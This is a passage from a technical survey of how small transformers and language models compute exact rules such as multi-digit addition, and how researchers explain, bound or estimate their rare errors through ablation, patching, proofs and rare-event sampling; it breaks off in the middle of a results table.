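The feed-forward layer then maps each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible cases to a digit. Ablation supports part of this account. Replacing the adding head's output with its average value raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. The mapping from 60 cases to digits is a plausible guess that the paper did not test.

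If this description is right, the network computes each digit of the answer using columns no more than two places to its right. It can correctly add 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column that sums to 9, but not 445 + 555, where it passes through two. The researchers predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it by experiment.

The description also predicts how often the network fails. Two random digits produce a carry with probability 0.45 and sum to 9 with probability 0.1. A carry followed by two columns that sum to 9 therefore has probability 0.45 × 0.1² = 0.45%. In five-digit addition this pattern can start in three places, so the predicted error rate is 1.35%. When Quirke and colleagues later trained a network of the same design, it got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26%, which agrees well with the prediction if the questions were random. The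 difference may come from the leading digits, for which the original network used an additional, more accurate method that nobody has explained.

One reported mistake does not fit this description, however. The network answered 0901 instead of 1001 to 555 + 446, as it would if it checked only the next column for a carry. The tens digits sum to 9, so such a network detects no carry there and leaves the hundreds digit at 9. A network that checks two columns ahead would get the hundreds digit right and answer 0001. But a network that checked only one column ahead would fail on about 17% of random five-digit questions, far more than the measured rate. The error rate therefore supports the original description, and the reported answer must have some additional cause.

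Quirke and colleagues added more long carries to the one-layer network's training data. This sped up training but did not lower the final loss, so a shortage of examples does not explain the failure. Using four or five heads in one layer did not help either, nor did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest design that substantially lowered the loss had two layers with three heads each.

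### A carry with three values

The two-layer networks solve the problem by allowing a third value for the carry. Each column gets one of these values:

- 1 if its digits sum to 10 or more, so it certainly produces a carry;
- 0 if they sum to 8 or less, so it certainly does not;
- U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9, so it produces a carry only if it receives one.

The units column can't receive a carry, so its value is 0 if its digits sum to 9. The carry into any other column is the nearest value to its right that is not U. For 555 + 446, the values from left to right are U, U and 1, so the answer begins with a 1. For 555 + 444, they are U, U and 0, so the answer begins with a 0. The two questions differ only in their last digit, so the network must take that digit into account before it writes the first digit of the answer.

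This is the left-to-right method that Quirke and colleagues derived from their networks, and it works for numbers of any length. Written as an ordinary program, it made no errors on a million additions. But only 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than 10 errors per million questions, and the 14-digit addition network made 199. Chance also had a large effect in subtraction, where two six-digit networks with the same design and number of training steps, but different random seeds, got 2 and 3,889 questions wrong.

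### Why random tests miss long cascades

The longest possible carry cascade in five-digit addition starts in the units column and continues through the other four columns. Its probability is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 45 per million. A test of 1,000 random questions has only a 4% chance of containing one. A network that failed on every such cascade and nothing else would still answer 99.9955% of questions correctly.

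Every additional digit makes the longest cascade ten times rarer:

| Digits per number | Probability of the longest cascade | Expected number in a million random questions | Number of such questions in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 45 | 450,000 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00045 | 45 billion |
| 15 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000000045 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

A ten-digit adder could thus fail on 45 billion questions and still almost certainly pass a random test of a million. Someone who knows that carries are difficult for the network can write down hundreds of these questions in a few minutes. Quirke and colleagues also used this knowledge in training, modifying 60% of the examples to include more of the known hard cases. Their networks learned to solve cascades such as 5555555555 + 4444444448.

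### What ablation and patching can establish

Quirke and colleagues tested whether the networks use the three-valued carry by searching each one for the parts that the method requires. They looked for nodes, meaning an attention head or feed-forward layer at a particular token position, that read the right digits and produced three groups of values for 0, 1 and U. They then ablated each candidate to check that the network failed on the expected kind of question. All 27 accurate networks that can add contained every required part in a workable order, although the parts' locations varied between networks.

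To test whether the network relies on the parts they found, the researchers also kept only the 48 nodes on their map of a five-digit adder and overwrote the other 104 with average values. The network kept 94% of its original accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 randomly chosen nodes instead. In a harsher test, they filled the unmapped nodes with values from different questions instead of averages, and the network kept 62% of its accuracy.

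In four networks they also used patching, which replaces an internal value with the one from a run on a different question. Patching in the opposite carry changed only the answer digit that depended on it, whereas patching in the same carry from another question did not change that digit. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the layer that combines the carry with the digit sum responded with a sudden jump. This matters for exactness because a sharp jump removes small errors in the signal, much as rounding does.

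These tests are harder to interpret when several heads carry the same information, because ablating one of them changes almost nothing and the head looks unimportant. This happened in a six-digit network that can both add and subtract. With only the mapped nodes intact, it kept 89% of its accuracy on addition, but only about half on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative one. Restoring about ten heads raised both subtraction figures to at least 94%. These heads pass on whether a column has to borrow from the next one. Together they determined the answer digit, but patching any single one had almost no effect.

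The tests give strong evidence about how the networks compute most answers, but weak evidence about their residual errors. A map that preserves 94% of a network's accuracy loses about 60,000 answers per million, while the full network gets fewer than 10 per million wrong, so the cause of those last few errors could easily lie outside the map. One possible cause is that the internal signals for "carry" and "no carry" were closer together in the networks for 10 to 13 digits, which would leave less room for noise. Quirke and colleagues did not test whether this causes errors. They also did not establish which head, if any, selects the column that decides the carry, and many of their detailed results come from a single network. They make no claim about large language models. Ruling out errors would require formal bounds that cover every input.

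### Counting brackets by averaging

A correct description of a network's method can also reveal errors that nobody has yet observed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made such descriptions easier to find by training language models on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

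One task is to close a list in Python with the right number of brackets. A flat list such as [1, 2, 3] ends with one bracket, and a nested list such as [[1, 2], [3, 4]] ends with two. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The model marks every opening bracket with a positive value.
2. An attention head that gives all tokens nearly equal weight takes the average of these values. The result serves as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.
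3. A later head compares the average with a threshold and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

The average is unreliable because it depends on the list's length as well as on the number of opening brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two among 10 has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens without further opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1, the same as for the short flat list, so no threshold can separate the two.

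Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of failure from this circuit and found both. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. It closed very long nested lists with only one. With a test set of only long lists, the model would seem biased towards a single bracket whatever the input.

Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they take a similar average. However, the blurring of softmax attention could also make other methods worse on long inputs.

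The circuit is also a simplified version of what the model does. By default, the search for small circuits accepted a loss of 0.15, which means the model typically gave the correct choice a probability of about 86%. A circuit this accurate can explain large, regular failures such as these two, but not errors that occur once in a million inputs. The researchers also removed some redundant parts by hand. In addition, the method uses sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

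### Intermediate values that the network does not use

The adders and the bracket model show why it is important to change a network's internal values, not just observe them. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) tests whether finding the results of a rule's steps inside a network is enough to conclude that the network follows those steps.

Their networks received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The rule is

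⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 123, B = 10 and D = 1, dividing by 10 and rounding down gives 12, and the remainder of 12 after division by 10 is 2, the tens digit. Darade and Thorat trained three transformers with ten layers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On combinations of number and base that were not in the training data, two of them made no errors and the third was right 99.5% of the time.

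They first looked for the intermediate results with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from a network's internal values. At the token for D, the probes recovered the power B^D almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in the quotient ⌊N/B^D⌋. The final answer appeared in the late layers, at the positions where the network writes its output. These results are what we would expect if the network worked through the formula from left to right.

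But patching contradicted this. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the token for D with the corresponding values from a different question. Take the question above, with the answer 2, and a second question with N = 456 and the same base and position, where the quotient is 45 and the answer is 5. If the output positions read the quotient from the token for D, patching should change the answer from 2 to 5. In the experiment, patching in values from a question with a different N or a different B never changed the answer. When only D differed, the answer switched to that of the other question in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore used this token only to determine which digit to give, even though the quotient was also present there.

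Another problem is that the probes could recover much of the information about the power and the quotient before training, when the weights were still random. A large network mixes its inputs in so many ways that a probe can find quantities the network has never learned to use. Training made the power and the quotient easier to recover, so the initial weights do not account for the whole result.

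Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. The set they found carried N, B and D mostly separately to the output positions, and networks restricted to it were still right 93.4% of the time. This suggests that the networks combine the three inputs only at the end. How they do so is unknown, and they might still compute a quotient there. The experiments therefore rule out one route for the intermediate results but leave open other ways of following the formula. They also don't explain the third network's mistakes. The patching results suggest looking for the cause at the output positions, although the probes alone might suggest a badly computed quotient at the token for D.

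## Proving or calculating how often a network is wrong

An account of a network's weights can explain most of its answers and still miss its last few errors. With a precise enough account, one can calculate how often the network is wrong. The result may be a guaranteed bound, which is a proof that the error rate is no higher than a stated figure, however badly the unexplained parts of the network behave. Or it may be a deduced estimate, which is a best guess based on the weights and on assumptions that could be false. A sampled estimate comes from running the network on random inputs and requires no knowledge of the weights.

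The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, works mainly on deduced estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how these differ from sampled estimates. Suppose a crude analysis of the weights predicts an average output of 0, but someone tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1, but the deduced estimate should be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the network's structure connects those 100 inputs to the others. The deduced estimate rises to 1 only when someone finds the reason for these outputs in the weights.

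### A network with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, which in a list of two is the position of the smaller number. The network for lists of two is recurrent, with two hidden units and ten weights, and its inputs are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong, and ARC was able to derive this rate from the weights.

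Call the hidden units u and v. Rescaling them, which does not affect the output, turns their input weights into +1 and −1. After reading x₀, the network holds

u₁ = max(0, x₀) and v₁ = max(0, −x₀).

After reading x₁, it holds

u₂ = max(0, x₁ − p·u₁ + q·v₁) and v₂ = max(0, −x₁ + r·u₁ − s·v₁),

where p and s are positive and at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. The score for "the second number is smaller" minus the score for "the first number is smaller" is

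D = B·v₂ − A·u₂,

where A and B are positive and come from the four output weights. The network answers "second" if D is positive and "first" if it is negative.

Each unit either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged. The plane of all pairs (x₀, x₁) therefore divides into regions in which D has the simple form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. Working through the cases gives six regions:

| Sign of x₀ | Range of x₁ | a₀ | a₁ | Answer |
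|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | below p·x₀ | B·r | B | "second", always right |
| Positive | between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | A·p + B·r | A + B | depends on the numbers |
| Positive | above r·x₀ | A·p | A | "first", always right |
| Negative | below q·x₀ | B·s | B | "second", always right |
| Negative | between q·x₀ and s·x₀ | A·q + B·s | A + B | depends on the numbers |
| Negative | above s·x₀ | A·q | A | "first", always right |

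All errors must fall in the two middle regions, which contain the line x₀ = x₁ where the right answer changes. The network switches its answer exactly on that line only if a₀ equals a₁. In the trained network, the two coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

Suppose a₀ is the larger one and both numbers are positive. The network then switches at x₁ = 1.0005·x₀, so it gets the pair 1 and 1.0003 wrong. It also gets 1,000 and 1,000.3 wrong, because multiplying both inputs by a positive number multiplies D by the same number. The wrong answers form a thin wedge between a line of slope 1 and a line of slope 1 + 1/2,048, which meet at an angle of 1/4,096 radians. With a wedge of the same size in the other middle region, the total angle is 1/2,048. Two independent standard normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is

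(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate.

These residual errors are systematic. They occur only when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05%, and within each wedge the network always errs towards the same answer. A test of 10,000 random pairs would still have a 46% chance of finding no errors. Whether the network is exact also depends on which inputs are allowed. If the inputs were two different whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, no pair would be close enough to fall into a wedge, and the same weights would execute the rule exactly.

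ARC also found weights that give the right answer for all real inputs. If p, q, r and s are all 1 and the output weights are +1 and −1, the middle regions vanish and D = 2(x₀ − x₁), which always has the right sign. Other weights are exact too, because exactness only requires that a₀ equal a₁ in both middle regions. Training, which adjusts the weights in small steps, came close to these two equalities but did not reach them.

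### Two ways to grade the calculation

We can judge a deduced estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computation. The analysis above takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, tracks how much an explanation leaves unexplained. It adds the surprise of the coincidences noted in the explanation to the surprise that remains once one knows the explanation. Both are counted in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, one for each output that could have been FALSE. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three quarters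 of random inputs, adds one bit but lowers the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. A full comparison of the gates shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. This explanation uses 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise.

For the ten-weight network, the total is about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent ones adds 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the four outer regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting its weights. That number is hard to measure, and ARC says only that 40 bits plausibly matches it.

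### From 10 weights to 432

Going through the regions one by one soon becomes infeasible, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network that ARC studied closely has four hidden units and 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's weights to reduce the number of cases. The resulting accuracy estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate.

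A network with 16 hidden units and 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, has so far resisted a full account. Parts of it are clear. Two of its units, numbers 2 and 4, approximately follow the rules

new unit 2 = max(0, unit 2 + unit 4) and new unit 4 = max(0, x − unit 2 − unit 4),

where x is the number just read. Together they store the largest number so far (or 0 if all were negative). Unit 2 holds the previous record, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beat it. After 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, for example, unit 2 holds 1.2 and unit 4 holds 0. Three further units build on these two. One computes how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far, and the other two do the same but leave one recent position out of the maximum. Leaving out a position is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new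 maximum is then the second-largest number. A hand-built network with 22 hidden units that computes the maximum with each of the ten positions left out in turn is right 99% of the time.

However, most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built network. It also had no way to account for the errors in its approximations, which grow as the units become more complex. Its description is therefore partial, and nobody can calculate the 95.3% from it. ARC has set this as an open challenge and says that matching the efficiency of sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

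Soon after the post appeared, one reader found that four units closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. When another reader set all inputs except the two largest to zero, the accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the errors occur because the other eight numbers interfere with the computation. This reader also found that the set of active units follows a predictable pattern after a large input, so the later steps combine into a single linear operation. Removing almost any unit lowered the accuracy sharply. These findings rely on patterns observed by running the network, while ARC had asked for an accuracy estimate that follows from the weights.

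### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

A guaranteed bound has to hold even if everything the analyst does not understand turns out as badly as possible. Gross and colleagues measured how much this weakens the bound for 151 transformers that output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it and copies what it attends to. By this description, a list such as 39, 39, 39, 40 is among the hardest, because 40 receives only about 53% of the attention.

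Running a network on all 16.8 million lists proves its accuracy, but the proof is long. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a network is right on every list that contains only the maximum, the last number and copies of one other number, it is also right on lists that mix several other numbers. For example, the correct answer for 40, 12, 39, 25 follows from correct answers on lists such as 40, 12, 12, 25 and 40, 39, 39, 25. The computation needed for this proof grows with the square of the list's length, while the computation needed to run every list grows exponentially.

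Even shorter proofs treat the parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each. The table shows results averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Lists with one other number | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Parts treated separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
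| Simplified direct path with a crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

(The direct path is a minor route by which the last number reaches the output without passing through the attention head.)

The proof that uses lists with one other number takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run every list. But it only shows that the networks are wrong on at most 4.7% of lists, and they are actually wrong on 0.08%. This bound is enough to show that the networks are good at the task, but not to distinguish an exact network from one with thousands of residual errors.

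The proofs that need less computation guarantee a lower accuracy because they combine worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network contributes 5 to the margin when some number y is small and 1 when y is large, and another part contributes 1 when y is small and 5 when y is large. The total is always 6, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 2. Gross and colleagues corrected for this by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the minima, which raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

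Small remainders cause a similar problem when nobody knows how they combine. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each with one dominant pattern plus weak, irregular remainders. In the full product, the dominant pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the remainders reinforce one another at every multiplication. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short argument for why such noise stays small.

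ARC concludes from this that guarantees are unworkable for large networks, because proving that something lacks structure is generally very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although most mathematicians expect it. ARC proposes making estimates that assume there is no structure, and revising them if someone finds some. Its deduced estimate for the same maximum-finding networks approximates the leftover terms instead of bounding them, and comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds do.

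Such an estimate can be wrong, however, without any sign of it in the calculation. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis showed that adding one attention head can make a transformer fail only on inputs with a certain pattern. An analyst who treated that head as noise would deduce too low an error rate. A proof would have to account for the head, which would make the bound looser.

### A layer that adds up rectangles

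Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, extended short proofs to a feed-forward layer. They studied networks that add modulo 59 with the "pizza" method, whose feed-forward layer has to turn waves at half of a frequency into waves at the full frequency. Earlier studies had checked this step by running all pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues explained it with the identity

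∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of the network's frequencies times 2π/59. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs, up to a constant factor. Each hidden unit has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve on the left. With 512 units shared among a few frequencies, the rectangles approximate the integral well.

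For Yip and colleagues' main network, the approximation was off by 3 to 5% on average, depending on the frequency. The bounds they could prove without running all the inputs were 48 to 70%. A bound below 100% is enough to show that the explanation captures something real, but these bounds are more than ten times the actual error because the proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that the errors of neighbouring rectangles never cancel out. The proof also bounds the error in the layer's output, not the number of wrong answers. That number is zero, since the networks were trained until they were right on all pairs.

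The analysis also showed how these networks handle the weak spot of the pizza method, pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on a circle. Most hidden units carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. Its contribution to the score is proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)), which supports the correct answer where the main signal fails. The explanation requires every hidden unit to have matching input and output frequencies, which was true in 100 of 151 networks.

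### Testing an explanation step by step

When a proof is out of reach, one can still measure how often an explanation disagrees with the network. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions for this. They divide the network and the explanation into matching steps and translate between the network's internal values and the explanation's symbols. The conditions are:

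- Each step of the explanation, given the network's own previous state, predicts the network's next state.
- The explanation, run from the start, predicts the network's state after every step.
- Replacing a single step of the network with the matching step of the explanation leaves the answer unchanged.
- Replacing everything up to a given step leaves the answer unchanged.

Each condition may fail on a share ε of inputs, which the researchers estimate from a sample. Testing each step only on its own is not enough, because the steps' errors can add up.

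Palumbo and colleagues' main example is a two-layer transformer that judges whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true, and is right on 99.76% of test formulas. They concluded that the first layer reads the clauses and that 34 units in the second layer test assignments of true and false to the variables. Their explanation of the first layer matched the network's state on every test formula, apart from the order of variables within a clause. For the 34 units, they tried a simple description and a more detailed one. The detailed one was better at predicting the internal state (ε was 18%, compared with 31% for the simple one) but worse at predicting the final answer (1.3%, compared with 0.3%).

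An explanation that differs from the network on even 0.3% of formulas is too coarse to account for the network's remaining errors, because the network is wrong on only 0.24% of them.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of how a network does modular addition, and it met all four conditions without a mismatch. The intermediate values are continuous, and this result depended on counting two of them as equal if both led to the same answer. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the explanation's second step failed to match on essentially every input. The explanation therefore predicts what the network does with these values better than it predicts the values themselves.

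### Probabilities too small to sample

One can try to estimate how often a particular rare event happens without explaining the whole network. For a network trained on a rule, that event would be a wrong answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of this problem in three small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a given token would get the highest score on random inputs. The true probabilities, which they measured with 2³² (4.3 billion) runs, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was allowed only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so ordinary sampling would nearly always miss the event and give an estimate of zero.

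One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the event is common and then corrects for the change. For example, a tester could run a ten-digit adder only on the longest carry cascades, which make up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of all questions. If the adder failed on half of them, they would contribute 2.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ to its error rate, which is too small to measure with random questions. Wu and Hilton's methods find suitable inputs automatically using the slope of the token's score.

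Their other approach uses the model's internal values just before the output. It splits the values from each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, so n runs yield n² artificial cases. This assumes the two parts are independent.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two. But it works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

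Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models and found that the ranking of the methods depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton's score was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. It penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as much as one that is ten times too high, and it is infinite if the estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had avoided infinite scores by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

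Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. The method starts with many random sets of internal values, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly changed copies of them, and repeats this until the sets produce the token. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep a tenth give 10⁻⁹. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method was the best on two of the three models and tied on the third. Recombining internal values tended to overestimate the rarest events, which made it the better choice when the score penalized underestimates more heavily. The new method sometimes greatly underestimated a probability because it draws internal values from a simplified model that can be inaccurate at the extremes.

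### Estimates without samples

ARC hopes to eventually do without samples. In its 2025 post, it conjectures that for any network, given a suitable explanation of its structure, one can deduce an estimate at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. It expects a substantial advantage over sampling for networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. Suppose an analysis of the structure shows that a failure requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating each probability separately takes about three million samples in total and, if the conditions are independent, gives a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. The main risk is that the conditions are not independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

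In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved an advantage over sampling for feed-forward networks with random weights. Their method follows the distribution of values through the network layer by layer, tracking the averages, how pairs of values vary together and, for greater accuracy, corresponding quantities for three or four values at a time. If the number of layers is fixed and the required accuracy is high enough, the method reaches that accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

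In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with a typical error of less than 30%.

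These networks are untrained, however, and a network that has learned a rule has weights that are far from random. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights, and they expect that estimates for trained networks will require information about how training produced the weights. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

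## Errors of large language models on exact rules

Researchers give large language models long problems with known answers and look for patterns in the mistakes, because nobody can yet calculate a model's error rate from its weights. Addition is a popular choice because each extra digit makes the problem longer without changing the rule.

### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them from 2025, on 100 random addition problems of each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for just the answer. Without code tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits, even though a response counted as correct if any number in it was the right sum.

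Most of the wrong answers fit one of two descriptions:

- Misalignment: the model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. An answer counted as misaligned if its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, for shifts of up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.
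- Close carry: the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10 (including any carry the column received). For 10 + 19 = 29, any answer in the thirties is a close carry error. Only the leftmost wrong digit counts.

Misalignments and close carry errors together cover 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close carry errors, and the other two made mostly misalignments. Both criteria are based on the beginning of an answer or its first wrong digit, so they describe how an answer first goes wrong but do not explain later errors in it.

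Misalignment is connected with tokenization, the way a model splits its input into tokens. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789, but 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The token 456 stands for 456 thousands in the longer number and 456 hundreds in the shorter one, and only the tokens after it show which. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. The misalignment rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which apparently groups digits in the same way, rose and fell with a period of three digits. The rates of the Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, had no such period. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o also tended to shift a number by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. But grouping can't be the basic cause of misalignment,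 because the models with single-digit tokens made more of these errors overall.

### Sums of up to 1,000 digits in late 2026

Newer models can add much longer numbers. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compared ten language models with a small model that does certified arithmetic. The strongest of the ten ran on 31 October 2026, with reasoning set to high and up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The table shows how many answers the three best closed models and the best open-weight model got right.

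| Model | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits (60) | Sums of 300 digits (20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (20) | Products of 2 to 20 digits (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |

Running out of tokens caused 9 of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors and most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made seven errors between them, all in answers that finished well within the limit and had the same form as correct ones. These answers differed from the true sums in between 1 and 637 digits. A lost carry can change a single digit, but a dropped or repeated digit shifts every digit after it, which could explain the larger counts.

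Mohsenvand let the models reason at length, while Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress precisely. The results also reveal little about rare errors, because a model that gets all 60 sums right could still have an error rate of almost 5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

### A formula for accumulating noise

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a formula for how accuracy falls with the length c of a repetitive task. They compare the language model with an imagined transformer that does the task perfectly and has slightly different weights. The argument has four steps:

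1. At each step of an addition, the perfect network attends to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. Slightly wrong weights give some attention to irrelevant tokens as well, which adds an error to the vector from which the network chooses its next token.
2. The input contains the same few digits again and again, and the same faulty weights process them each time. The errors therefore tend to point in the same direction. Over c tokens they add up to an error proportional to c, whose variance grows as c². (Unrelated errors would partly cancel, and the variance would grow only as c.)
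3. The network outputs a wrong token when the length of the error vector exceeds a threshold τ. The whole answer is right if even the largest error vector stays below τ.
4. This largest error has components in q directions, roughly one for each plausible wrong token. Each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²c².

The accuracy a is then the probability that the squares of q such components add up to less than τ². With r = qσ²/τ², this probability is

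a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ(s, y) is the integral of t^(s−1)·e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The parameter r measures the noise per token.

For q = 2, the formula becomes a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

The formula also determines how accuracy falls on very long tasks. When c is large, y = q/(2rc²) is small, so e^(−t) is close to 1 over the whole range of integration and γ(s, y) is close to y^s/s. Since s is q/2 and y is proportional to 1/c², accuracy falls as c^(−q). With q = 2, doubling the length eventually divides accuracy by four. If the variance grows as c^(2α) instead of c², the same steps give c^(−αq). (Raju and Netrapalli's main text has −2αq as the exponent, but the expansion in their appendix agrees with −αq.)

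The second step of the argument can't hold at every length, because attention takes a weighted average of stored values and its error therefore can't exceed the spread of those values.

### Eight tasks and one failure

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts, usually with 200 problems at each length. They fitted r and q separately for each model and task. At a length of 1/√r, the formula gives an accuracy between 55% and 73% for all but one of the fitted values of q, so 1/√r is roughly the length at which a model starts to fail. The table lists this length, with q in brackets.

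| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
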